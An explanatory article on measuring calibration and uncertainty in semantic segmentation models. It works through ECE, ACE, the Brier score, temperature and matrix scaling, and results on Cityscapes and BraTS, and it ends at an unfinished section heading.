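# Measuring calibration and uncertainty alongside accuracy in semantic segmentation

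## What a segmentation model outputs and what accuracy scores ignore

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image. The result is a mask, an image of the same size in which each pixel holds a class label instead of a colour. Common uses include autonomous driving and medical imaging. Neural networks now do most of this labelling, and for each pixel they also produce a probability for each class. Most benchmarks score only the labels. A model that gives 99% probability to its mistakes can therefore rank above a slightly less accurate model whose probabilities drop wherever it is wrong.

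### From logits to a label

Take a network with three classes: road, sidewalk and person. At each pixel its last layer outputs three unbounded numbers, the logits, one per class. Suppose they are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the sum:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities come out at 0.67 for road, 0.24 for sidewalk and 0.09 for person. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, so the pixel becomes road. The confidence is that highest probability, 0.67. Entropy is an uncertainty value that uses all three probabilities:

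H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy at this pixel is 0.83, using natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, log 3 ≈ 1.10, when all three classes are equally probable.

Doubling the logits to 4.0, 2.0 and 0.0 leaves the pixel labelled as road, but raises the confidence to 0.87 and lowers the entropy to 0.44. Because the mask doesn't change, any score computed from the mask alone stays the same.

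Confidence and entropy mostly move in opposite directions, but they can disagree about which of two pixels is more uncertain. A pixel with class probabilities of 0.52, 0.48 and 0 has a confidence of 0.52 and an entropy of 0.69, while one with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 has both a higher confidence, 0.60, and a higher entropy, 0.95. Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich (2025), in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy*, prefer entropy as the uncertainty measure because the top probability alone does not show whether the remaining probability is on one other class or spread over many. The practical importance of this difference is less clear. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, used confidence for their main experiments, repeated them with entropy and got similar results.

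### Two ways to score a mask

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. Mean intersection over union, or mIoU, is the more common score. It is the average over classes of TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of pixels of the class that were labelled correctly, FP is the number of pixels wrongly given the class's label, and FN is the number of pixels of the class that were given another label. Benchmarks normally sum these counts over all their images before dividing.

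Both scores come from a confusion matrix, a table of true against predicted classes. Here is one for 1,000 pixels of a street scene, again with three classes.

| True class | Predicted road | Predicted building | Predicted person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 580 | 20 | 0 | 600 |
| Building | 15 | 360 | 5 | 380 |
| Person | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |

The diagonal adds up to 950, so pixel accuracy is 95%. For road, the intersection is 580 and the union is 580 + 19 + 20 = 619, so the IoU is 0.937. The IoU is 360 / 406 = 0.887 for building and 10 / 25 = 0.400 for person. The mIoU is the mean of the three, 0.741.

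Suppose the model now misses every person, labeling as building the 10 person pixels it had right. Pixel accuracy falls from 95% to 94%. The person score drops to zero, the building score falls to 0.865, and mIoU falls from 0.741 to 0.601. If the model had instead mislabeled 10 road pixels as building, pixel accuracy would also have fallen by one point, but mIoU would have fallen only to 0.729.

In Cityscapes, a benchmark of mostly German street scenes, the eight moving classes (people, riders and six kinds of vehicle) cover on average only 8% of the pixels in an image, according to *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019). A model that misclassified all of those pixels could still reach a pixel accuracy of about 92%. Its mIoU could not exceed 11/19, or 58%, because eight of the 19 scored classes would have an IoU of zero.

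mIoU gives every class equal weight, but within a class, large objects count more than small ones because every pixel counts equally. A pedestrian close to the camera may cover a hundred times as many pixels as one across the junction. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, proposed a second score that gives the pixels of small instances more weight. They shrank the correct masks by a factor of eight, enlarged them again and scored the result as if it were a prediction. It scored 90.7% on the ordinary measure but 82.8% on the instance-weighted one.

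### Equal masks, different warnings

Neither score uses the probabilities. Suppose two models, A and B, both produce the mask in the table, with 950 pixels correct and 50 wrong, so both have an mIoU of 0.741. A has a confidence of 0.95 on every pixel, while B has 0.95 on the correct pixels and 0.50 on the wrong ones. A driving system that rechecked every pixel with a confidence below 0.9 would recheck exactly the 50 wrong pixels in B's output and none in A's.

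One might expect B to win on any sensible measure of confidence, but A is the better calibrated of the two. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct predictions. Of all the pixels with a confidence of 90%, as de Jorge and colleagues illustrate it, 90% should be correct. Model A has a confidence of 0.95 everywhere and is right on 95% of pixels, so its calibration is perfect. Model B's pixels at 0.95 are all correct, a gap of 0.05, and its pixels at 0.50 are all wrong, a gap of 0.50. Weighted by the number of pixels, B's average gap is about 0.07. (The expected calibration error, or ECE, is an average of this kind.)

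Uncertainty quality is how well uncertainty separates wrong pixels from correct ones, and B has it while A lacks it. De Jorge and colleagues measure it as misclassification detection. They sort all predictions from least to most confident, and ideally every wrong prediction comes before the first correct one. B's pixels sort perfectly, but A's cannot be ordered because they all share one confidence value.

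No model that outputs this mask can be perfectly calibrated and also separate its errors completely by confidence. Complete separation means every pixel in the low-confidence group is wrong, so perfect calibration would require a confidence of zero there. But the highest of three class probabilities is always at least one third. The conflict is small, because the average calibration gap can be as low as 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017, and with 19 classes it could be under 0.003. In practice a model can come close to both ideals, but a good value on one is not evidence of a good value on the other.

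Both definitions also allow a model to be overconfident in the middle of the image and underconfident at the edges, yet still look calibrated overall. *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022) addresses this with a stricter definition, which requires confidence to match the probability of being correct at every confidence level and at every position in the image.

Real models fall between A and B. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), a test of uncertainty estimates on street scenes, shows uncertainty maps from several methods next to the pixels each misclassified, and no method flagged all of its errors. Here, reliability means calibration and uncertainty quality together, as it does for Landgraf and colleagues. De Jorge and colleagues also include robustness, which is how little a model's scores worsen when conditions differ from those in training.

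### Where the labels come from

All these scores require correct masks for comparison, and so does ordinary, or supervised, training, which fits a network to images that people have annotated by hand. For Cityscapes, annotation and quality control took more than 1.5 hours per image on average, or roughly 4,500 hours for the 2,975 training images. Annotating more images does improve accuracy. An early network called FCN-8s reached an mIoU of 58.3% after training on 500 finely annotated images, and 65.3% after training on 3,475. Semi-supervised training aims for a similar gain without the extra annotation by combining a small annotated set with many unannotated images, on which the model's own predictions commonly serve as training targets. Landgraf and colleagues use as little as one thirtieth of the Cityscapes training labels, which is about 100 images and 150 hours of work. The often-repeated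 figure of 1.5 hours is ten years old, however, and the survey *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) reports that semi-automatic tools have since made annotation faster, so the time saved today is probably less than that figure suggests.

Most of the evidence on semi-supervised training discussed here comes from two datasets. Cityscapes contains 5,000 finely annotated images of 2048 × 1024 pixels, about two million pixels each, taken from a moving car in spring, summer and autumn. Cordts and colleagues deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. They divided the images by city into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. They withheld the test annotations, so researchers computing their own measures generally use the 500 validation images. Annotators labelled 30 classes, 19 of which count in the benchmark.

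Pascal VOC 2012 consists of everyday photographs from Flickr. It has 20 object classes, such as dog, chair and bottle, plus a background class for everything else. The official split is 1,464 training, 1,449 validation and 1,456 test images. Many papers, including *Efficient Smoothing of Dilated Convolutions for Image Segmentation* (2019), use an enlarged training set of 10,582 images with extra annotations.

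### Pixels without a label

Even an annotated image has pixels with no valid class. These unlabelled pixels, called void in the datasets, differ from those in the unannotated images used in semi-supervised training, where no pixel has a label.

Void pixels in Cityscapes have several origins. Some show the recording car's own bonnet at the bottom of the frame, and others fall in a thin, unusable strip at the image edge. Some objects fit none of the classes. Annotators were also told to choose void wherever they could not tell what a region showed. In addition, the published class list marks parking areas, rail tracks, caravans, trailers, guard rails, bridges, tunnels and pole groups as void for evaluation.

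Pascal VOC has less need to mark unusual objects as void, because it counts a lamp or a suitcase as background. Its void pixels mainly form a border around each object, five pixels wide according to a Sabancı University project report, *the application of convolutional neural networks to semantic segmentation*. *Object Boundary Guided Semantic Segmentation* (2016) adds that the label also covers occluded objects that are hard to recognise. The border covers imprecisely drawn edges, so *CascadePSP* (2020), a paper on refining masks, had to relabel 500 of the validation segmentations to get the exact edges its evaluation needed.

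About 10% of the pixels in the Cityscapes fine set have no label. Cordts and colleagues count 9.43 billion annotated pixels, while five thousand images of that size contain 10.49 billion. The same paper gives a higher annotation density, 97.1%, probably because that figure leaves out the bonnet and the edge strip. Dataset Ninja's *Cityscapes Dataset*, a page of statistics from a software vendor, puts these at 5.9% and 1.31% of the average image, which together account for nearly all of the difference. If so, most of the skipped area is harmless, and the part that shows the actual scene is around 3%, plus whatever belongs to the excluded classes. For Pascal VOC, Dataset Ninja's *PASCAL VOC 2012 Dataset* gives an average of 5.5% void per image, though single images range from 0.17% to 92%.

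These figures cover all 5,000 Cityscapes images and the combined training and validation sets of Pascal VOC, so they are only estimates of the share of void pixels in each validation set. The Cityscapes estimate should be close, because Cordts and colleagues balanced the splits by region, city size and season. Counting the void pixels in the public validation masks would give the exact share.

Scoring skips these pixels because, without a true class, a prediction is neither right nor wrong. Human annotators also disagree more on them. Cordts and colleagues compared two annotators' labels for the same 30 Cityscapes images. The annotators agreed on 96% of all pixels, and on 98% of those that neither had marked void. Measures of confidence skip these pixels too. *Semantic Prism* (2026), a paper on generative segmentation, reports calibration and the ranking of errors alongside mIoU, and excludes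 ignored pixels from all of them.

The drawback is that a model can output anything in these regions, with any confidence, without affecting its scores. Landgraf and colleagues show a Cityscapes image with an unlabelled region near the centre. A supervised model produced noisy labels there, with high uncertainty. UniMatchV2, a semi-supervised method, predicted several people in the same region with low uncertainty. This is one image, and neither output can be scored without annotation, but a downstream planner would have to treat those people as real.

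One remedy is to score the void pixels. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) argues that annotators mark a region invalid because its content is uncertain, so a model should have lower confidence there than on valid regions. Its metric changes every prediction below a confidence threshold to "invalid" and tracks the score as the threshold changes. This reasoning applies better to dark parts of night scenes than to void regions in general. *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (2023) used a trained network to search the Cityscapes annotations for mistakes, and found images where annotators had overlooked stretches of road, sky, car or sidewalk and left them void, so high confidence is correct on those pixels. Training on void has also caused problems. When *Entropy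 Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) retrained a network to give high entropy on void objects, the network became better at detecting those objects in the validation images, but entropy also rose on many pixels of the ordinary classes.

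## Measuring and correcting calibration error over pixels

To compute the expected calibration error, or ECE, one sorts the pixels into bins by confidence. Each bin has a gap between its mean confidence and the share of its pixels with the correct label. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of pixels in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of pixels in bin m, n is the total number of pixels, acc(m) is the share of correct pixels in bin m, and conf(m) is the mean confidence in that bin. For example, 1,000 pixels might be divided into three bins.

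| Confidence | Pixels | Mean confidence | Correct pixels | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 150 | 0.80 | 105 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Above 0.9 | 800 | 0.98 | 776 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

The ECE is 0.028, which some papers would report as 2.8%. This model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. ECE doesn't show this because it uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence, so papers often add a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. Overconfident bins lie below the diagonal.

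### Bins

With a single bin for all 1,000 pixels, the mean confidence is 0.929, the accuracy is 0.911 and the ECE drops to 0.018, because the underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. Splitting a bin never lowers the ECE and can raise it, so a result with 10 bins can look slightly better than one with 50. The difference is small over the range people normally use. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, recomputed ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins on three datasets and got nearly the same values and the same ranking of methods.

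Bins of equal width fill very unevenly, because most pixels have a confidence close to 1. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (Viti and Holler, 2026) therefore places the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of pixels. De Jorge and colleagues tried both types of bin on street scenes, along with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which needs no bins, and got almost identical results. They also found that a random sample of 10,000 pixels per image gives a stable estimate, although a Cityscapes image has two million.

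Those two million pixels are not independent observations. If the model labels a truck as a bus, that one mistake may produce 50,000 wrong pixels. Standard bounds on statistical error assume independence, so Viti and Holler derived a new one that accounts for each pixel's influence on its neighbours. Anyone who only needs an error bar can resample whole images instead of pixels, as Kirscher and colleagues do.

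### Pooling pixels or averaging over images

Wang, Gong and Wang (2022), in *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models*, compute ECE separately for each image and then take the mean. Pooling the pixels from all images first can give a much lower ECE. For example, a model might assign a confidence of 0.80 to every pixel in two images of equal size, and be right on 90% of the pixels in one and 70% in the other. Each image has an ECE of 0.10, so the mean is 0.10. The pooled pixels have an accuracy of 80%, which matches the confidence, so their ECE is zero.

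De Jorge and colleagues use this kind of cancellation to prove that a method that adjusts confidence image by image, or region by region, can reduce the calibration error in every part and still increase the pooled ECE. Suppose someone recalibrates the two images separately, and both end up overconfident by 0.05. The error in each image has halved, but the pooled ECE has risen from zero to 0.05.

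### Top class or every class

The formula above uses only the highest probability at each pixel. Static calibration error, or SCE, makes the same comparison for every class. Among pixels that the model gives a 10% probability of being a person, 10% should show a person, whatever class it predicted there. *CARD* (2026), a paper on MRI segmentation, computes SCE by binning the pixels once per class and averaging the results over classes. A planner that slows down for a 10% chance of a pedestrian depends on this kind of calibration, which top-class ECE does not measure. But with 19 classes, most of the probabilities at most pixels are correctly close to zero, so SCE tends to be small even for a mediocre model.

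*DA-Cal* (2026), a paper on calibration when a segmentation model moves to a new domain, deals with class imbalance more directly by computing each calibration measure per class and then averaging over classes, as mIoU does. The rider class therefore counts as much as the road class.

### Unlabelled pixels

Leaving out unlabelled pixels has a large effect on ECE. If a scorer counted the roughly 10% of Cityscapes pixels without a label as errors, and the model's mean confidence on them was 0.7, those pixels alone would produce an ECE of about 0.07. By comparison, the eight networks for which de Jorge and colleagues list Cityscapes values have an ECE between 0.0065 and 0.0193.

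Kirscher and colleagues report an ECE of 0.063 for a single network on Cityscapes. Their main experiments use 20 classes instead of the usual 19, which suggests that they counted void as a class. They also average ECE over images. Their network is also different, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap between 0.063 and 0.02 is a real difference in calibration. ECE values from different papers are rarely comparable unless all of these choices match.

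### How easy regions hide errors

In the previous section's example, people covered 20 of 1,000 pixels. Suppose a model mislabels half of those 20 pixels, assigns all 20 a confidence of 0.9, and is perfectly calibrated on the other 980. Its ECE is 20/1,000 × 0.4, or 0.008. That is excellent by the standards of published results, even though the model is badly overconfident about people.

The same effect appears in real medical images. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.0201 over whole images but 0.169 on the foreground. *CARD* avoids the problem by widening the correct mask by 10 pixels and scoring only that region.

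Kirscher and colleagues report a more extreme case on BraTS, a set of brain tumour scans. A correction called ensemble temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.340 to less than 0.001, but average calibration error (ACE), which gives every occupied bin equal weight, nearly doubled from 0.087 to 0.166. The average log loss after correction was 0.010. A wrongly labelled voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) has a log loss of at least 0.69, because its true class has a probability of at most 0.5, so at most about 1.5% of voxels can be wrong. Nearly all of the original ECE must therefore have come from underconfidence on correct voxels, most of them background. The correction removed that underconfidence but made calibration worse at the rarer confidence levels.

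*Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) recommends ACE for this reason, since ECE is insensitive to errors that are few but clinically important. In the three-bin table ACE is 0.07, against an ECE of 0.028. The disadvantage is noise, because a bin with 12 pixels counts as much as one with a million. ACE values changed more with the number of bins than ECE did in the tests by Kirscher and colleagues, who also had to pool the pixels because single images gave unstable values. (In *CARD*, confusingly, ACE stands for adaptive calibration error, a name that normally refers to ECE with equally filled bins.)

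Errors also concentrate at the edges of objects. Wang and colleagues found that, within the bounding boxes of objects, pixels on boundaries were less well calibrated than the rest. *Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty* (Zeevi, Lieffrig and colleagues, 2025) proposes a boundary-aware ECE that groups pixels by their distance from the true boundary instead of by confidence. The metric compares mean uncertainty with the error rate in each distance band and gives the most weight to the bands nearest the boundary. On Cityscapes, the uncalibrated five-network ensemble of Kirscher and colleagues had an ordinary ECE of 0.058 and a boundary-aware ECE of 0.170.

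There is little evidence that this measure is better than ECE. Zeevi and colleagues took prostate scans from 36 cases and made two uncertainty maps for each, one diffuse and one concentrated at boundaries. The concentrated map scored better in 89.6% of comparisons under the boundary-aware measure and in 83.3% under ordinary ECE, but their tests don't show that the difference is statistically significant. They also assumed that the concentrated map was better. Because the measure uses only the mean of each band, a model that gave every pixel in a band the same uncertainty could score perfectly.

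### A perfect score with no information

Ordinary ECE can be zero over the whole image even when the confidence map doesn't show which pixels are more likely to be wrong. Model A in the previous section had an ECE of zero with a confidence of 0.95 everywhere. Anyone can build such a predictor by measuring a model's accuracy on some annotated images and assigning that number to every pixel. Its pooled ECE on new images from the same source will be close to zero. Computing ECE for each image and then averaging partly exposes this trick, because accuracy varies from image to image while the confidence stays the same.

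In deferral, a system hands the pixels it is unsure about to a person. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) argues that even a perfectly calibrated model may not indicate which pixels to hand over.

The Brier score and the log loss reward both calibration and the separation of wrong pixels from correct ones. To score confidence in the predicted label, let c be the confidence at a pixel and let o be 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not. The Brier score is the mean of (c − o)² over all pixels. The log loss is the mean over all pixels of −log c where the label is correct and −log(1 − c) where it is wrong. In the multi-class versions, the Brier score sums the squared errors over the class probabilities, and the log loss is −log of the probability given to the true class. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

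The Brier score separates neatly into parts. In a group of pixels that share the confidence c, with a share a of them correct, the mean squared error is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

Averaging over all groups k, with weights wₖ and overall accuracy ā, gives

Brier = Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The calibration term, Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)², is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of taking their absolute values. The subtracted term, called resolution, is large when accuracy differs strongly between confidence levels, which is necessary for confidence to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. The remaining term, ā(1 − ā), depends only on overall accuracy. The identity is exact if every group has a single confidence value, and approximate if bins contain a range of values.

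Model B had the same confidence as A except on the 50 wrong pixels, where B's confidence was 0.50. Here are the scores for both models.

| Model | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.199 |
| B | 0.073 | 0.015 | 0.048 | 0.015 | 0.083 |

A is better on ECE, but B is better on both proper scores. B's resolution is as large as it can be at this accuracy, so its Brier score consists only of the calibration term.

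Both scores also depend on factors other than calibration, though. At 90% accuracy the remainder is 0.09 instead of 0.048, so a more accurate model can get a better Brier score despite worse calibration. Log loss is also unbounded. A wrong pixel with a confidence of 0.999 adds 6.9 to the sum, while no pixel can add more than 1 in the Brier score above, so a few annotation mistakes can raise log loss substantially. Because both scores average over pixels, road and background dominate them as much as they dominate ECE.

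### Correcting confidence after training

The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single temperature T before softmax. T is the value that minimises log loss on annotated images held out from training. With T = 2, the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 become 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0, and confidence in the top class drops from 0.67 to 0.51. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. Scaling keeps the order of the classes at each pixel, so the mask stays the same, although the order of pixels by confidence can change.

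A single temperature must work for pixels both in the middle of a road and at the edge of a bicycle. The other common methods are more flexible. In the table, z denotes the logits at a pixel and p denotes the pixel's probabilities.

| Method | Input to softmax | Fitted numbers for 20 classes | Can change the mask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z / T | 1 | No |
| Vector scaling | each logit times its own factor, plus its own constant | 40 | Yes |
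| Matrix scaling | Wz + b, where W mixes the classes | 420 | Yes |
| Dirichlet calibration | W log p + b | 420 | Yes |
| Local temperature scaling | z / T, where a small network predicts T for each pixel | 3,507 | No |
| Selective scaling | z / T₁ for suspected errors, z / T₂ for the rest | a small classifier and two temperatures | No |

Ensemble temperature scaling, the method in the BraTS example, mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes. It also doesn't change the predicted mask.

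In the breast ultrasound study, a spatially varying temperature, which is a form of local scaling, reduced the whole-image ECE from 0.0201 to 0.0095 and the foreground ECE from 0.169 to 0.081. The foreground ECE was still about four times the uncalibrated model's whole-image ECE.

Histogram binning corrects confidence using observed frequencies instead of a temperature. If 70% of the calibration pixels in a bin with a mean confidence of 0.8 are positive, every later pixel in that bin gets 0.7. Viti and Holler prove a guarantee for this method in two-class segmentation: with a probability the user chooses, the calibration error at every output value stays below a set limit. They report useful guarantees from as few as 50 images, because each image contributes many pixels even after allowing for dependence between them. One drawback is that all pixels in a bin get the same value. Correcting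 a bin from 0.55 to 0.45 also changes the predicted label of its pixels.

### Five networks on three datasets in 2022

Wang and colleagues made the first broad comparison of such methods for segmentation. They used five networks that were strong in 2022, including the transformer-based SegFormer and Segmenter. They measured calibration on familiar data using ADE20K (150 object and scene classes), COCO-164K (171 classes) and BDD100K (19 classes of street scenes). They split each validation set into images for fitting, tuning and testing the calibrators, with 50, 50 and 900 images respectively for BDD100K. They repeated everything three times.

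Selective scaling is their own method. A small neural network looks at the class probabilities of a pixel and guesses whether the label is wrong. Suspected errors get a temperature above 1, and for an overconfident model the other pixels keep their original confidence. These are the mean ECEs over the five networks:

| Dataset | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Selective scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
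| ADE20K | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.082 |
| COCO-164K | 0.159 | 0.157 | 0.105 |
| BDD100K | 0.062 | 0.052 | 0.037 |

Selective scaling had the lowest ECE for every network on every dataset. ECE fell steadily as the small network found a larger share of the errors. Wang and colleagues mention higher entropy as a side effect.

Local temperature scaling gave a higher ECE than no calibration in 13 of the 15 cases. Kirscher and colleagues later got good results from it on Cityscapes, also with 50 images. A difference in input may explain this. Wang and colleagues fed both the image and the logits to the network that predicts temperatures, while Kirscher and colleagues' network, judging by its size, received only logits. When de Jorge and colleagues compared the variants, logits alone worked better for most networks on images like those used for training.

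Wang and colleagues also looked for causes of miscalibration. Larger versions of SegFormer had a higher mIoU but also a higher ECE. Averaging predictions over six image scales improved both metrics. For Segmenter, mIoU rose from 0.515 to 0.535, and the paper's text reports that ECE fell from 0.86 to 0.78. These ECE values should almost certainly be 0.086 and 0.078, since the results table gives 0.087 for the same network. The effect of training on larger image crops is unclear, because the main text reports lower ECE with larger crops while a caption in the supplement describes the opposite trend for four models.

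The selective scaling paper's main explanation is that wrong predictions contribute more to miscalibration than correct ones, but its test of this is weak. It computes ECE separately for the two groups and finds a much higher value for the wrong predictions. Among wrong pixels, accuracy is zero, so ECE is just the mean confidence. Among correct pixels, it is one minus the mean confidence. A perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.9 everywhere would therefore score 0.9 on its wrong pixels and 0.1 on its correct ones. The comparison provides little evidence about overconfidence, though the results for selective scaling don't depend on this argument.

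### When a calibrator depends on an arbitrary constant

Kirscher and colleagues, writing in July 2026, examine two faults that segmentation inherited from methods designed for classifying whole images. One is that vector scaling can give different results for two pixels with identical probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output but can change the result of scaling. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for road, sidewalk and a third class give a road probability of 0.67, and so do 12, 11 and 10. If vector scaling multiplies the sidewalk logit by 1.1 and leaves the other two unchanged, the first pixel's logits become 2, 1.1 and 0, and it is still classified as road, with a probability of 0.65. The second pixel's logits become 12, 12.1 and 10, and it is now classified as sidewalk.

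Temperature scaling doesn't have this problem, because dividing the logits by T only rescales the constant added to them. Vector scaling has it unless all its factors are equal, and matrix scaling has it unless all rows of W have the same sum. Local temperature scaling in its original form also has it, because the network that predicts the temperature takes raw logits as input. Image classification has one such constant per prediction, but segmentation has one for every pixel, and Kirscher and colleagues show that it varies a good deal within an image. They measured it as log Σ exp(zᵢ), which rises by the amount added to the logits. Its standard deviation within an image averaged 1.1 for aerial photographs of roads, 2.5 for Cityscapes and 8.8 for BraTS.

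A simple fix is to force the rows of W to have equal sums, or to give the calibrator log-probabilities instead of logits, which removes the constant. Dirichlet calibration already uses log-probabilities. Some detectors of unfamiliar inputs rely on the constant, but there is no obvious reason for a method meant to correct probabilities to depend on it.

### When calibration changes the mask

The other fault is that a calibrator can relabel pixels. Kirscher and colleagues trained their networks on the sum of cross-entropy, which is the log loss over classes, and a loss based on the Dice score. Dice is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is closely related to IoU and also gives small classes weight. They then fitted the calibrators on cross-entropy alone, which averages over pixels, so a calibrator can lower its loss by assigning a small class's pixels at an uncertain boundary to other classes. Overfitting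 adds to this, because a matrix with 420 entries is fitted on only 50 images.

On Cityscapes, matrix scaling changed the label of 3.8% of pixels. About half of those changes turned a correct label into a wrong one, and 30% did the reverse. Pixel accuracy therefore fell by only about 0.8 points, but the Dice score fell from 79.4 to 73.4. On BraTS, just 0.1% of voxels changed label, but Dice fell from 76.9 to 68.4.

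Requiring that a calibrator never change the predicted class leaves few options. If two classes have almost equal logits at some pixel, adding a constant that favours one of them can reverse their order. Kirscher and colleagues prove that a matrix calibrator that never changes the top class is equivalent to temperature scaling. They instead fit a separate matrix calibrator for each predicted class, constrained to keep that class on top, which requires about 8,000 parameters for 20 classes.

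### What the matched comparisons found

To isolate each fault, they compared calibrators that differ as little as possible apart from the property in question. The networks were ensembles of five models built with nnU-Net, a framework that configures itself to the dataset. On Cityscapes they used the 500 validation images, with 50 for fitting, 50 for tuning and 400 for testing, and repeated the split three times. These are the Cityscapes results for an ensemble that averages logits:

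| Calibrator | Log loss | Dice | ECE | Boundary-aware ECE | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 79.4 | 0.058 | 0.170 | 0.122 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.338 | 79.4 | 0.012 | 0.079 | 0.039 |
| Local temperature scaling on log-probabilities | 0.342 | 79.4 | 0.010 | 0.075 | 0.029 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.404 | 73.4 | 0.045 | 0.156 | 0.072 |
| Matrix scaling with equal row sums | 0.328 | 72.8 | 0.034 | 0.098 | 0.046 |
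| Dirichlet calibration | 0.324 | 70.4 | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.040 |
| Dirichlet calibration per predicted class | 0.341 | 74.2 | 0.035 | 0.115 | 0.067 |
| Matrix scaling per predicted class, top class fixed | 0.327 | 79.4 | 0.038 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

Removing the dependence on the constant clearly helped matrix scaling on street scenes. Equal row sums reduced log loss by 0.076 (95% interval 0.028 to 0.125), and the intervals for ECE and boundary-aware ECE also exclude zero. On BraTS, where the constant varies most, none of the improvements was statistically significant. The spread of the constant therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the repair will help, perhaps because fitting can make a calibrator insensitive to the constant if the fitting images vary enough. On the aerial photographs, Dirichlet calibration gave small but significant gains, while equal row sums made boundary-aware ECE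 slightly worse. For local temperature scaling, only one of the gains across the three datasets was significant. Consistency is the main reason to use the repair, though there is solid evidence that it improves calibration for matrix scaling on street scenes.

Keeping the mask fixed did little harm to calibration on Cityscapes. Compared with the unconstrained per-class version, the constrained one recovered 5.2 points of Dice and had lower log loss and boundary-aware ECE, but higher ACE. On the aerial photographs, the unconstrained version was better calibrated. This is plausible because those images have only two classes, so the constraints remove a third of an already small set of free parameters.

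A separate check repeated the Cityscapes comparisons on single networks, scoring the usual 19 classes and excluding void pixels. Removing the dependence on the constant lowered ECE by 0.022 for SegFormer-B0, a small transformer, and by 0.012 for nnU-Net. Fixing the mask raised the Dice score by about 2 points for SegFormer-B0 and about 9 for nnU-Net. The effects are therefore not limited to ensembles or to scoring 20 classes.

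For a street-scene model, the table supports starting with temperature scaling. It fits a single parameter and reduced ECE from 0.058 to 0.012 without changing the mask, while a calibrator with 8,000 parameters reduced it only to 0.038. The larger calibrator had the lower log loss, 0.327 against 0.338, so the choice between them depends on which score one trusts. Wang and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ECE by only 1% to 16%. The two groups used different networks and datasets, and neither paper shows which of these matters. Both average ECE over images, so the averaging doesn't explain the difference in results. Kirscher and colleagues recommend comparing several calibrators on images not used for fitting or the final test.

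## Measuring whether uncertainty finds the errors

A system that rechecks doubtful pixels needs uncertainty values that are higher where the predicted label is wrong. The simplest test is to pick a threshold, call every pixel above it uncertain and the rest certain, and count the correct pixels in each group. Here are the counts for a model with 50 errors in 1,000 pixels.

| | Certain | Uncertain | Total |
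|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 790 | 160 | 950 |
| Inaccurate | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

In *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti and Gal (2018) proposed three scores based on such a table. The subscripts below identify the table's cells, so n_ic is the number of inaccurate but certain pixels.

p(acc|cer) = n_ac / (n_ac + n_ic) = 790 / 800 = 0.988

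p(unc|inacc) = n_iu / (n_iu + n_ic) = 40 / 50 = 0.80

PAvPU = (n_ac + n_iu) / (n_ac + n_au + n_ic + n_iu) = 830 / 1,000 = 0.83

PAvPU stands for patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty, because Mukhoti and Gal counted small patches, but the formula works equally well for pixels.

The first two scores ignore the 160 false alarms, pixels that are correct but uncertain. Mukhoti and Gal intended this, since a model can be right about a class it has rarely seen and still have good reason to be uncertain. The drawback is that lowering the threshold never reduces p(unc|inacc), which reaches 1 once every pixel is uncertain. PAvPU does count false alarms, but it can be higher for a model that gives no warnings at all. In this example, raising the threshold until no pixel is uncertain increases PAvPU from 0.83 to 0.95, which is the pixel accuracy.

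### Patches on Cityscapes

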